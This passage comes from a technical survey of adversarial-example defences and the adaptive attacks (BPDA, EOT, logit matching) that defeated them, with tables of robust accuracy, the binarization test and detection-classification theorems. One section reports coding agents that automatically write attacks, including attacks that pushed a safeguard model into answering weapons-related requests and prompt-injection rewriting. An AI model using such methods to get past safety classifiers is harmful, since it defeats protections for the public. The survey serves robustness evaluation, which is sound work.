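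The attacker counters randomness with expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging the slopes over many random draws at every step. If three runs give slopes of +3, −1 and +4 for a pixel, the average is +2, and the attacker brightens the pixel even though one slope was negative. One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each ImageNet photograph before classifying it. Its developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack had left it with 32.8% accuracy. EOT reduced the accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as misclassified only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten runs.

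BPDA also defeated PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defence that Uesato and colleagues broke with a different method. The attack reduced the defence's accuracy with an ordinarily trained classifier from 46% to 9%.

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training proved less robust than adversarial training alone. The combination had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, but BPDA cut this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combined network had been trained on images from a weak attack, so it never learned to withstand a strong one.

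The two defences without obfuscated gradients were adversarial training and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not bring either below its claimed accuracy.

### Adaptive attacks that were still too weak

Developers responded to this lesson, at least formally, by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none of the defences in the 2017 re-test had been tested this way, but a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each built on a different idea, and got around all of them. Three of the thirteen, by their own account, still had no adaptive evaluation. The paper reported results for every defence selected, and the developers of twelve replied and confirmed them.

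The attacks on the thirteen defences needed no new techniques. PGD, BPDA and EOT were all well known, and many of the defences' developers had used them. The developers went wrong in how they put the attacks together, so Tramèr and colleagues described their whole process, including hunches and failed attempts, instead of only the attack that finally worked.

Tramèr and colleagues began by reading each defence's paper and code for reasons why it might fail, and then tried the simplest attack that could exploit one of those reasons. A simple attack is easier to diagnose when it fails, because plain gradient descent on one loss has few parts that could be at fault. One detector's developers had attacked it with a sum of four losses, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four at once.

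A simple attack is usually enough to break a complicated defence. One classifier ran three networks and combined four scores for each class, but only one score differed much between classes. Attacking that score alone brought accuracy below 5%. On MNIST, the same classifier was so erratic that it had a 5% to 10% chance of mislabelling an unmodified digit. An attacker could therefore resubmit the digit until it was mislabelled. This satisfies any limit on how much the image may change, but it shows that the classifier is unreliable more than that it is vulnerable to designed inputs. Tramèr and colleagues then found images that fooled it nine times out of ten.

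An attack should also target the whole defence. Mixup inference blends each input with several other images and averages the network's answers. Its developers tested it by averaging the results of several attacks that were each ineffective. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the blending step, and accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without blending.

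The least obvious requirement is that the loss be consistent, meaning a higher loss always brings the attacker closer to success. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and returned the class whose detector scored highest. The developers' attack used the highest score among the wrong classes as its loss. Suppose the true class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. Adding 3 to every score raises the loss from 2 to 5, but the true class still wins, 8 to 5, so even an attack that found the highest possible loss could fail. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised the score of one chosen wrong class relative to the other classes, tried each wrong class in turn, and cut the defence's accuracy from 55% to 37%.

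The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for some of the thirteen defences. The budget is about 0.031 except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | How it works | Earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Combines networks trained to differ | 48.4% | 0% |
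| Error-correcting codes | Combines many two-way classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and fills them in | 35% | 15% |
| Class detectors, highest score wins | One detector for each class | 55% | 37% |
| Class detectors checking a classifier | Rejects labels that the detector doubts | 30% | 11% |

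The last two rows show two versions of one defence at a false positive rate of 5%, and neither fell to zero. Tramèr and colleagues thought a much better attack was unlikely because the defence was simple, its detectors behaved like those of other robust models, and doubling the number of steps and adding restarts gained only one more percentage point.

### Three of the attacks in detail

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to disrupt the network's gradients. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) become (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, the output jumps to (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0). The loss therefore jumps between many small regions, and the gradient in one region gives no information about the next.

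Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD with 400 steps instead of the developers' 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack found some adversarial images, seemingly by luck. They then averaged the slope over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps, which smooths out the plateaus. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to zero for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. This attack needs two million slope calculations per image, but the threat model set no limit on computation, and Athalye and colleagues had already argued that making a defence slower to attack does not make it more robust.

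Ensemble diversity took far less ingenuity to break. Its developers had tested it with ten steps of PGD, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, which is too few for the attack to converge. Tripling the step size alone reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Fifty steps reduced it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then used a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image that the network already mislabels and works back towards the original. One run of this attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and a few repeats reduced it to 0%.

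The third case is a detector called The Odds are Odd. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the winning class's lead over each other class shrinks, on the assumption that noise disturbs adversarial images more than natural ones. Suppose the detector flags any drop above 3, and noise cuts a natural image's lead from 6 to 5. An image made with PGD might have an exaggerated lead of 20 that noise cuts to 8. An image made with Carlini and Wagner's attack barely crosses into the wrong class, so its lead might go from 0.5 to −4. The detector flags both adversarial images, because their leads drop by 12 and 4.5.

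The developers had tried an adaptive attack, PGD with EOT, which finds images that keep their wrong label under noise. It did nothing about the exaggerated lead, and they reported catching 71.4% of adversarial images at ε = 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal. They took a natural image xₜ of another class and searched for an x′ within the budget that minimized

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z is the list of logits. An image whose logits match those of a natural image has an ordinary lead. This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A more expensive version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%, because its thresholds had to be looser to avoid extra false alarms. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

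All thirteen evaluations were wrong, but Tramèr and colleagues say some of the ideas behind the defences may still have value. They found that ME-Net's underlying network, trained on damaged and repaired images, had gained a little real robustness. They could not reduce its accuracy under attack below 10%, even after removing the random repair step.

### Telling a weak attack from a strong defence

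Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspect the attack instead of crediting the defence:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on distortion fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The original papers often contained such results. For thermometer encoding, adversarial images made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack only cut it to 80%. The error-correcting defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, a budget that lets an attacker turn every image the same flat grey and so hold any classifier to about 10%. The attack had failed because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable, but the defence's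 developers read the same graph as evidence that they were not masking gradients.

These are passive signs, and a weak attack may produce none of them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes an active check, the binarization test, which plants an adversarial example in a modified copy of the defence and tests whether the developers' attack finds it.

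The test starts from an ordinary image and the budget ε. The tester draws 999 random variants of the image from inside the budget and typically one more from its outer edge, then runs the original and all the variants through the defended network up to its last layer. The tester replaces that layer with a new one, trained to answer 0 for the original and the inner variants and 1 for the edge variant. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the edge variant is an adversarial example by construction, because it is within the budget and gets a different answer from the original. If the layer can't separate them, the tester skips that image. The earlier layers are unchanged, so anything in them that hinders an attack is still present in the modified network.

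The tester then runs the original attack on the copy and repeats the procedure for many images. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 images and required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. They also tried random guessing, with roughly as many tries as the real attack gets. If guessing succeeds about as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative. The test can also be too hard if the new layer leaves so little room around the planted example that even a good attack misses it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't get a near-perfect score on any version, it has failed the test.

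Detectors need two tests. In the regular test, the detector must also not flag the planted image. But the detector was tuned for a different task and may rarely flag anything, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. The inverted test reverses the detector's decision, so the planted image is one that the detector flags, and the attack has to find a flagged image. An attack that passes both tests must be taking the detector into account.

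Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to thirteen published defences, including three detectors. Tramèr and colleagues had broken several of the thirteen. The original attacks failed in eleven cases. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The remaining two are a better test of the method because nobody yet knew they were weak.

Sarkar and colleagues tested their defence with an attack that found the planted example only 4% of the time, because a bug let some of the network's internal statistics keep changing while the attack ran. With the bug fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0 on the test and cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. Yang and colleagues tested their detector with an attack that ignored the detector. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that also imitated the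 internal features of a natural image scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two flawed evaluations for different reasons. The developers of EMPIR, a defence that combines networks of different numerical precision, had set their attack to move away from the label the network predicted instead of the true label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't catch this because the modified copy always starts with the right answer. For the other defence, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

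A failed test removes the evidence that a defence is strong, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak. A pass doesn't establish robustness either, since an attack may find the planted example and still miss others. The test also assumes a linear last layer, so developers of other designs would have to adapt it.

All thirteen original evaluations were faulty, so the study provides little evidence of how often the test would reject a sound one. Four of the later, successful attacks also failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that those attacks could be improved, which is plausible, though even a mediocre attack was enough to refute the original claims.

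### Agents that write the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They were referring to fixed tools such as AutoAttack, a standard suite that only partly succeeded against two defences they broke completely. Unlike these tools, a language model can read a defence's code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well language-model agents do this.

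The AutoAdvExBench benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences taken from research code and 24 from a Google self-study course, whose code is short and easy to follow. An agent gets a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. It succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy without an attack. The best combination of agents succeeded on 87% of the course defences and 37% of the research ones.

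| Attacker | Textbook code | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models had almost the same success rate on textbook code, but the newer one broke more than twice as many research defences. A test on textbook code alone would have missed most of the improvement. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

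The preprint *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also records where an agent got stuck, with the job split into four steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at that point, got 31 of the 51 defences to run on an image in the required form. It obtained usable gradients for 22, a working one-step attack for 13 and a successful iterative attack for 11. Much of the difficulty was with software. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Other failures had a more familiar cause, obfuscated gradients, which the agent never worked out how to fix. In one case it wrote its own substitute gradient, which returned the sum of the pixels. The runs cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

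A successful attack on this benchmark doesn't always refute the original claim, because the benchmark uses standard budgets (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST) regardless of what the developers claimed. For example, it includes the honeypot defence, whose developers claimed robustness only at 0.01. A 100% success rate may also be out of reach, because the research set includes several forms of adversarial training, which may really keep more than half of their accuracy under attack. This could explain some of the gap between textbook and research code.

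An agent's failure to break a defence is even weaker evidence that the defence is robust. The best attack in the preprint left an implementation of the error-correcting defence with 63% accuracy, although Tramèr and colleagues had reduced that defence's accuracy to below 5% five years earlier.

More recent work has agents improve the attack algorithm itself. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues gave a coding agent existing white-box attacks against language models and let it test and revise them without human help. Against one target, the safeguard model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the agent's attacks succeeded up to 40% of the time on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. *Claudini* proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence. That seems reasonable, since the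 agent found stronger attacks without expert help, and a developer who had tested the model only against the older methods would have badly overestimated its robustness.

Other researchers have automated adapting an attack to a defence, but not inventing the attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its attacker rewrites those instructions for each defence, and the results show that fixed sets of attacks often make defences look better than they are.

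People may still be needed for some of this work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts that the strongest attack on an image defence was usually code that a person had written for the purpose. In 2025, human experts still regularly succeeded against language models where automated attacks had failed.

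## Fourteen detector claims and the trivial attack on overlapping classes

Breaking a detector takes an attack designed for it, and until someone builds one, readers have to decide whether to believe the developers' figures. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) offers a check that needs no attack. It proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Researchers have tested robust classifiers far more thoroughly than robust detectors, so readers can judge a claim about a detector by what it implies about a classifier.

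Defence A is an invented CIFAR-10 classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Defence B, also invented, can reject images as well as classify them, and its developers report 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best real classifier at 4/255 reached about 79% at the time, so researchers would have doubted defence A immediately. Defence B would have been harder to judge, because many researchers assumed that detection was easier than classification and they had no long-standing detector to compare it with. According to the theorem, the two claims are equivalent except for computing time.

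### Scoring a model that may reject

Tramèr measures such a model by its robust risk with detection:

E[ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

The symbol ⊥ means rejection, and the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. An image x counts as an error if the model mislabels or rejects it, or if the model accepts and mislabels some permitted variant x′. Rejecting an altered variant is not an error, but rejecting the unaltered image is, because otherwise a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

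Suppose a model mislabels or rejects 8 of 100 unaltered images, and an attacker finds variants of another 17 that the model accepts and mislabels. The model's robust risk with detection is 25%, and its robust accuracy with detection is 75%.

### From a detector to a classifier

The proof gives a recipe for the classifier. Given an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
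2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use that image's label. If there is none, guess.

If a detector is robust at distance ε on an original image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂, then the label must be right whenever the detector accepts x̂, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the detector rejects x̂, the search always finds an accepted image, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image x′ first, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and x̂ is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is within ε of x. Within that distance the detector either gives the right label or rejects, so the label it gives x′ is right. The new classifier is therefore correct wherever the detector was robust, and its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's at ε.

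Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets a string that is neither codeword, such as 110, and knows that an error has occurred. Picking the nearest codeword repairs one flip (110 becomes 111) but gives the wrong answer after two, so the code detects up to two errors but corrects only one. In the theorem, the original images correspond to the codewords and the attacker's change corresponds to the noise.

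The argument relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. It doesn't apply to adversarial patches, such as stickers on a road sign, when their size is the number of adjoining pixels they cover, because that measure breaks the rule.

### From a classifier to a detector

The theorem has a converse, which turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that catches attacks of size up to ε. The detector rejects x̂ whenever some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label from x̂. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, to an x̂ that the classifier mislabels, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it correctly. That point is also within ε/2 of x̂, and its label differs from that of x̂, so the detector rejects x̂.

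A detector built from a classifier also rejects unaltered images that lie near a boundary between classes, so its accuracy on ordinary images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. The reverse construction, which builds a classifier from a detector, does not reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof requires a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, but not always under ℓ0, because no image lies halfway between two images that differ in one pixel.

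### The audit

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors, comparing the robust accuracy claimed for each at ε with the accuracy of the best available classifier at ε/2. Few developers had reported the robust risk with detection. Where they gave a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR, the share of adversarial images that the detector misses), Tramèr used a bound:

robust risk with detection ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error

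The CIFAR-10 detector of Raghuram and colleagues, from *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), had a false positive rate of at most 20%, a false negative rate of at most 19% and a clean error (the share of unaltered images that the model mislabels) of 5%. These add up to 44%, so the claim amounts to a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The developers' real claim may be stronger, because the sum may count an image twice, for instance if the model both mislabels and flags it.

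The table shows seven of the fourteen detectors, under their developers' names.

| Detector | Data and budget ε | Claimed at ε, with rejection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Roth (The Odds are Odd) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
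| Jha | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| Yu | ImageNet, ℓ∞, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

*When Not to Classify* (Miller and colleagues, 2017), for example, claims an accuracy of 75% for its detector at ε = 2.9. By the theorem, a slow classifier built from this detector would label 75% of images correctly after any change of up to 1.45. The best classifier anyone had built reached 30% at that distance. It is much more likely that the attacks used to test the detector were too weak than that it contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, especially since most of the fourteen detectors had never been tested against an adaptive attack.

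Twelve of the fourteen claims implied a classifier better than the best one known. Tramèr describes all twelve as far better, but the margin is only seven percentage points for Feinman's detector and two for Yu's.

The two that passed were Jha's and The Odds are Odd. The check can expose an implausible claim, but a plausible one may still be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated The Odds are Odd, which detected none of their adversarial images.

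For a few defences, a mathematical proof guarantees the robust accuracy, so a weak attack cannot have inflated it. The best such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. These results are close to what the theorem predicts. Tramèr discounts the match somewhat, because with unlimited computing time anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the budget.

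### Whether a slow classifier is surprising

The classifier in the theorem is impractically slow because its second step searches an enormous space of images for one that a neural network accepts, and no efficient method is known for that. A detector's developers could therefore accept the theorem and what it implies about their detector without seeing a problem, since very slow classifiers may be far more robust than practical ones.

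Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the missing ingredient seems to be data. Adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images but fail on new ones. The slow classifier's success would still be surprising, because it needs no training data beyond what the detector used and uses its extra computation only when it labels an image. This argument is based on experience and is not a proof. Other researchers have constructed artificial problems in which robust classification is impossible only because computation is limited, but the theorem does not extend those results to detectors.

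*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies the case in which attacker and defender both have limited computing power. It compares detecting a bad input with mitigating it, which means answering correctly anyway. It finds the two equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, where one question has many acceptable answers, it constructs an example in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, under some standard and some stronger cryptographic assumptions.

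In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, a later version of the work, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) explain why Tramèr's theorem does not apply in this setting. The attacker may submit any input, not just a small change to an ordinary one, and the detector only has to flag the attacker's inputs at a different rate from natural ones. They replace the theorem with a dichotomy in which every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands every attacker or a single attack that fools every defender, provided that the winning side has roughly the square of the loser's resources (for example, a million units of computing against a thousand).

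The proof depends on each input having one right label, so that when two models disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong and the defence can flag it. But two different answers to a request for a poem can both be fine. Gluch and colleagues show that the dichotomy fails for some generative tasks when the advantage is less than quadratic, and leave open whether it holds for larger advantages.

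### What a rejection costs

The robust risk with detection includes no penalty for rejecting an altered image, however slight the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object to this in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly smudged speed-limit sign that it could have read, a person may have to take over. Raghuram had also worked on one of the detectors in the audit.

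Their example is CCAT, a defence that trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on adversarial images and rejects inputs with low confidence. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of 0.02 or less was enough to cause a rejection, so an attacker who only wanted to make the system useless would almost always succeed.

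Chen and colleagues therefore add a rejection loss that depends on the size of the change. In the simplest version, rejecting a change of up to α₀ε counts as a full error, and rejecting a larger one doesn't count as an error. Setting α₀ to 0 gives Tramèr's measure, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary robust risk, under which every rejection is an error. CCAT's loss on MNIST was 0.245 with α₀ = 0 and 0.994 with α₀ = 0.05. In another version, the loss for rejecting a change of size r is (1 − r/ε)^t, which falls gradually as r grows. With t = 2, rejecting a change of size ε/2 counts as a quarter of an error.

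They also generalise the converse theorem. The detector in that theorem rejects every image within ε/2 of a boundary between classes, which gives the most protection against wrong labels but also rejects many images that have changed only slightly. A narrower band is sometimes better. Suppose every original image lies at least 0.75ε from the nearest boundary, and the detector rejects only images within 0.25ε of one. A change of up to 0.5ε then leaves the image outside the band, with its correct label. A larger change, up to ε, may carry the image over the boundary, but by at most 0.25ε, so the detector rejects it.

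Their defence, CPR, applies this by running PGD around each incoming image and rejecting the image if PGD finds a different label nearby. They attacked it both with images meant to be misclassified but still accepted and with slight changes meant to get an image rejected. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with α₀ = 0.1, the better version of CPR had a loss of 0.429, against 0.500 for the best competing method.

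CPR's robust accuracy with detection was 57%. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier with 57% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. Real classifiers had already reached 79%, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt the figure. However, the figure comes from the developers' own evaluation, and CPR needs about ten extra forward and backward passes through the network for every image.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, use the converse to build a different kind of defence. Their model can reject inputs, and it also learns from the unlabelled test images, including any that an attacker has altered, which is called transduction. For the same separation between classes, their guarantee tolerates changes three times as large as an earlier guarantee for transduction alone. They acknowledge that the procedure may find no model that meets its conditions.

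A practical version had 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Palumbo and colleagues call this a significant improvement on the best previous result, 66.6%, but the 66.6% is for classification without rejection. Going by the theorem, a fairer comparison is the 79% at 4/255, which the new defence does not reach. This comparison is still rough, because the theorem is about detectors that are fixed before the attack.

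### A budget larger than the gap between classes

Raghuram and colleagues reported a stranger result on MNIST. Under adaptive attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, their detector missed at most 5% of the adversarial digits and flagged at most 20% of the ordinary ones, which implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74%.

Tramèr noticed that 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker who starts from a 4 can therefore often submit a real 9 from the dataset. The detector accepts it and correctly classifies it as a 9, but this counts as an error because robust risk is computed with the original image's label. The attack is trivial in the sense that it succeeds without exploiting any flaw in the model.

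Any detector must make an error here, because accepting the 9 means failing on the 4 that the attacker started from, and rejecting it means rejecting an ordinary digit. Tramèr concludes that an attack within this budget can trivially reduce a detector's accuracy to chance.

The budget rests on the false assumption that a change of up to 8.9 leaves a digit's true label unchanged. The trivial attack's success therefore refutes the claim as the detector's developers stated it, but it doesn't count against the detector itself or show how the detector would perform with a smaller budget.

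The reported 74% still shows how weak the developers' attack was. Many images within the budget would have counted as errors, and anyone could have found them by looking through the dataset, but the attack missed most of them. This is a good reason to also doubt the same detector's 56% on CIFAR-10, where the overlap between classes is less obvious.

Even a budget below the distance to the nearest digit of another class may be too large. The dataset contains only some of the possible 9s, and a person might read a 4 as a 9 after a much smaller change, as happened with a certified digit classifier.

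### The lowest error any classifier can reach

In a two-class problem, one can calculate how many errors an attack budget of ε forces on every possible classifier. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, start from pairs of examples, one from each class, that lie within 2ε of each other. An attacker can move both examples to their midpoint. The classifier must give that point one label, so it gets at least one of the two wrong.

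The minimum error depends on how many such pairs there are, using each example only once. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible, supplies the answer. Moving an example of one class onto an example of the other is free if they are within 2ε and costs 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost, and the two classes are equally common, then

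lowest possible error = (1 − C) / 2

Suppose class A has examples at 0 and 10 on a line, class B has examples at 1 and 20, and all four are equally likely. With a budget of 0.6, an attacker can make two examples coincide if they are at most 1.2 apart, and only 0 and 1 are that close. The best plan moves 0 to 1 at cost 0 and 10 to 20 at cost 1, so C is 0.5 and the lowest possible error is 25%.

The obvious classifier, which puts its boundary between 0 and 1 at 0.5, makes no mistakes without an attacker. Under attack it fails on both examples, since 0 can move to 0.6 and 1 can move to 0.4, and its error is 50%. Moving the boundary to 0.4 protects the example at 1 completely and leaves only the one at 0 vulnerable, which lowers the error to the minimum of 25%.

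A detector does better because it can reject inputs in the disputed zone. It outputs "A" below 0.4 and "B" above 0.6, and rejects everything from 0.4 to 0.6, so both examples are safe. As the budget grows, the detector has to reject a wider zone, which works until the budget reaches 1. The attacker can then turn the example at 1 into the example at 0, which the detector must accept as an ordinary member of class A, and an error of 25% becomes unavoidable. The classifier already failed at a budget of 0.5, which is the factor of two from Tramèr's theorem.

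With a budget of 1, the attacker submits a real member of the other class, whereas with a budget of 0.6 the attacker submits something like 0.5, which belongs to neither class. If every permitted change keeps the true label, then 0.5 is an A because it is within 0.6 of 0, and also a B because it is within 0.6 of 1. These labels contradict each other, so an error at 0.5 is no evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

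Real classes are usually more spread out. Suppose the values in two classes follow normal distributions with means of −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. Without an attacker, the best classifier misclassifies 2.3% of values. With a budget of 1, the attacker can shift every value one unit towards the other class, which raises the lowest achievable error rate to 15.9%. With a budget of 2, the attacker can make the two distributions identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

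Bhagoji and colleagues applied their formula to images, using 2,000 from each of two classes in three datasets. Adversarially trained networks did worse than the theoretical minimum, and the gap grew with the budget. Training failed altogether above an ℓ2 budget of 3.8 for telling 3s from 7s on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST detector's budget of 8.9 corresponds to 4.45 for a classifier. The detector claim therefore implied that a classifier could handle all ten digits at a budget where Bhagoji and colleagues could not train one to tell 3s from 7s.

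The gap was largest on CIFAR-10, where making the classes indistinguishable takes a much larger budget than on the other two datasets. Overlap therefore explains little of why CIFAR-10 classifiers are weak at ordinary budgets. Under ℓ∞ limits, the pairs of classes were so well separated that the bounds were hardly worth reporting. These figures describe the sampled images, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs of images.

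*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends the bound to attacks that no distance describes, such as erasing pixels. In general, the extended bound gives only a minimum error, which even the best classifier may not achieve. It is exact for distances under which every two inputs have a point halfway between them, the same condition that the converse theorem needs. Several earlier theories derived adversarial examples from a classifier's mistakes on ordinary inputs, but this bound can be above zero even for a classifier that makes no such mistakes, as the boundary at 0.5 shows.

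### Overlap without an attacker

Classes can also overlap in a benchmark that involves no attacker. Researchers often test anomaly detectors, which flag inputs unlike the normal ones, by splitting a labelled dataset. They train the detector on nine classes, treat the tenth as the anomaly, and repeat this for each class. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) found in *Testing the Test* that this procedure can fail when the tenth class lies among the other nine.

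They measure overlap as the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class, which they call leakage. They find these neighbours by comparing either raw pixels or the compressed codes that a neural network computes. If four of an image's five neighbours have another label, its leakage is 0.8. With ten equally common classes mixed at random, the average would be about 0.9.

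The table gives the average leakage and how often a held-out class produced an area under the ROC curve below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The second figure is an average over three standard scoring methods.

| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Held-out classes below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Compressed | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
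| CIFAR-10 | Compressed | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette | Compressed | 0.84 | 50% |

On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the detectors ranked anomalies as more normal than the normal images for almost half of the held-out classes. Reversing the scores would correct the rankings for those classes but make them wrong for the others, and nobody using a detector in practice knows in advance which kind of anomaly will appear. Ascárate and colleagues argue that a better detector doesn't solve this either, since it may score well by exploiting quirks of a particular split.

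Leakage is an imperfect warning sign. The compressed version of Fashion-MNIST had the lowest leakage of all six, yet 23% of its held-out classes fell below 0.5. The overlap also differs from the one on MNIST at 8.9, because it comes from the representation, not the true labels. People can easily tell a CIFAR-10 truck from a frog even when their pixels are close, so a representation that separates the classes better might fix the benchmark. Overlap also matters for human and machine-written text, but it is less clear that such a representation exists there.

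## A certified digit classifier and perturbations that change the true label

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues published an MNIST classifier that provably gives at least 87% of the test digits the correct label and keeps that label for every altered version within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered digits within the same budget until people read them as other digits. The classifier agreed with people on 63% of the images that a program had altered (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of those that a researcher had altered by hand.

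A budget of 0.4 is large when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, which is enough to add a new grey stroke and fade an old one.

### When the digit changes and the answer doesn't

Tramèr and colleagues write O(x) for the true label of an image x, with ⊥ for images that show no recognisable digit. Ordinary attacks change the model's answer and leave O(x) the same. An invariance adversarial example does the reverse. Starting from a correctly classified image x, it is an image x* for which

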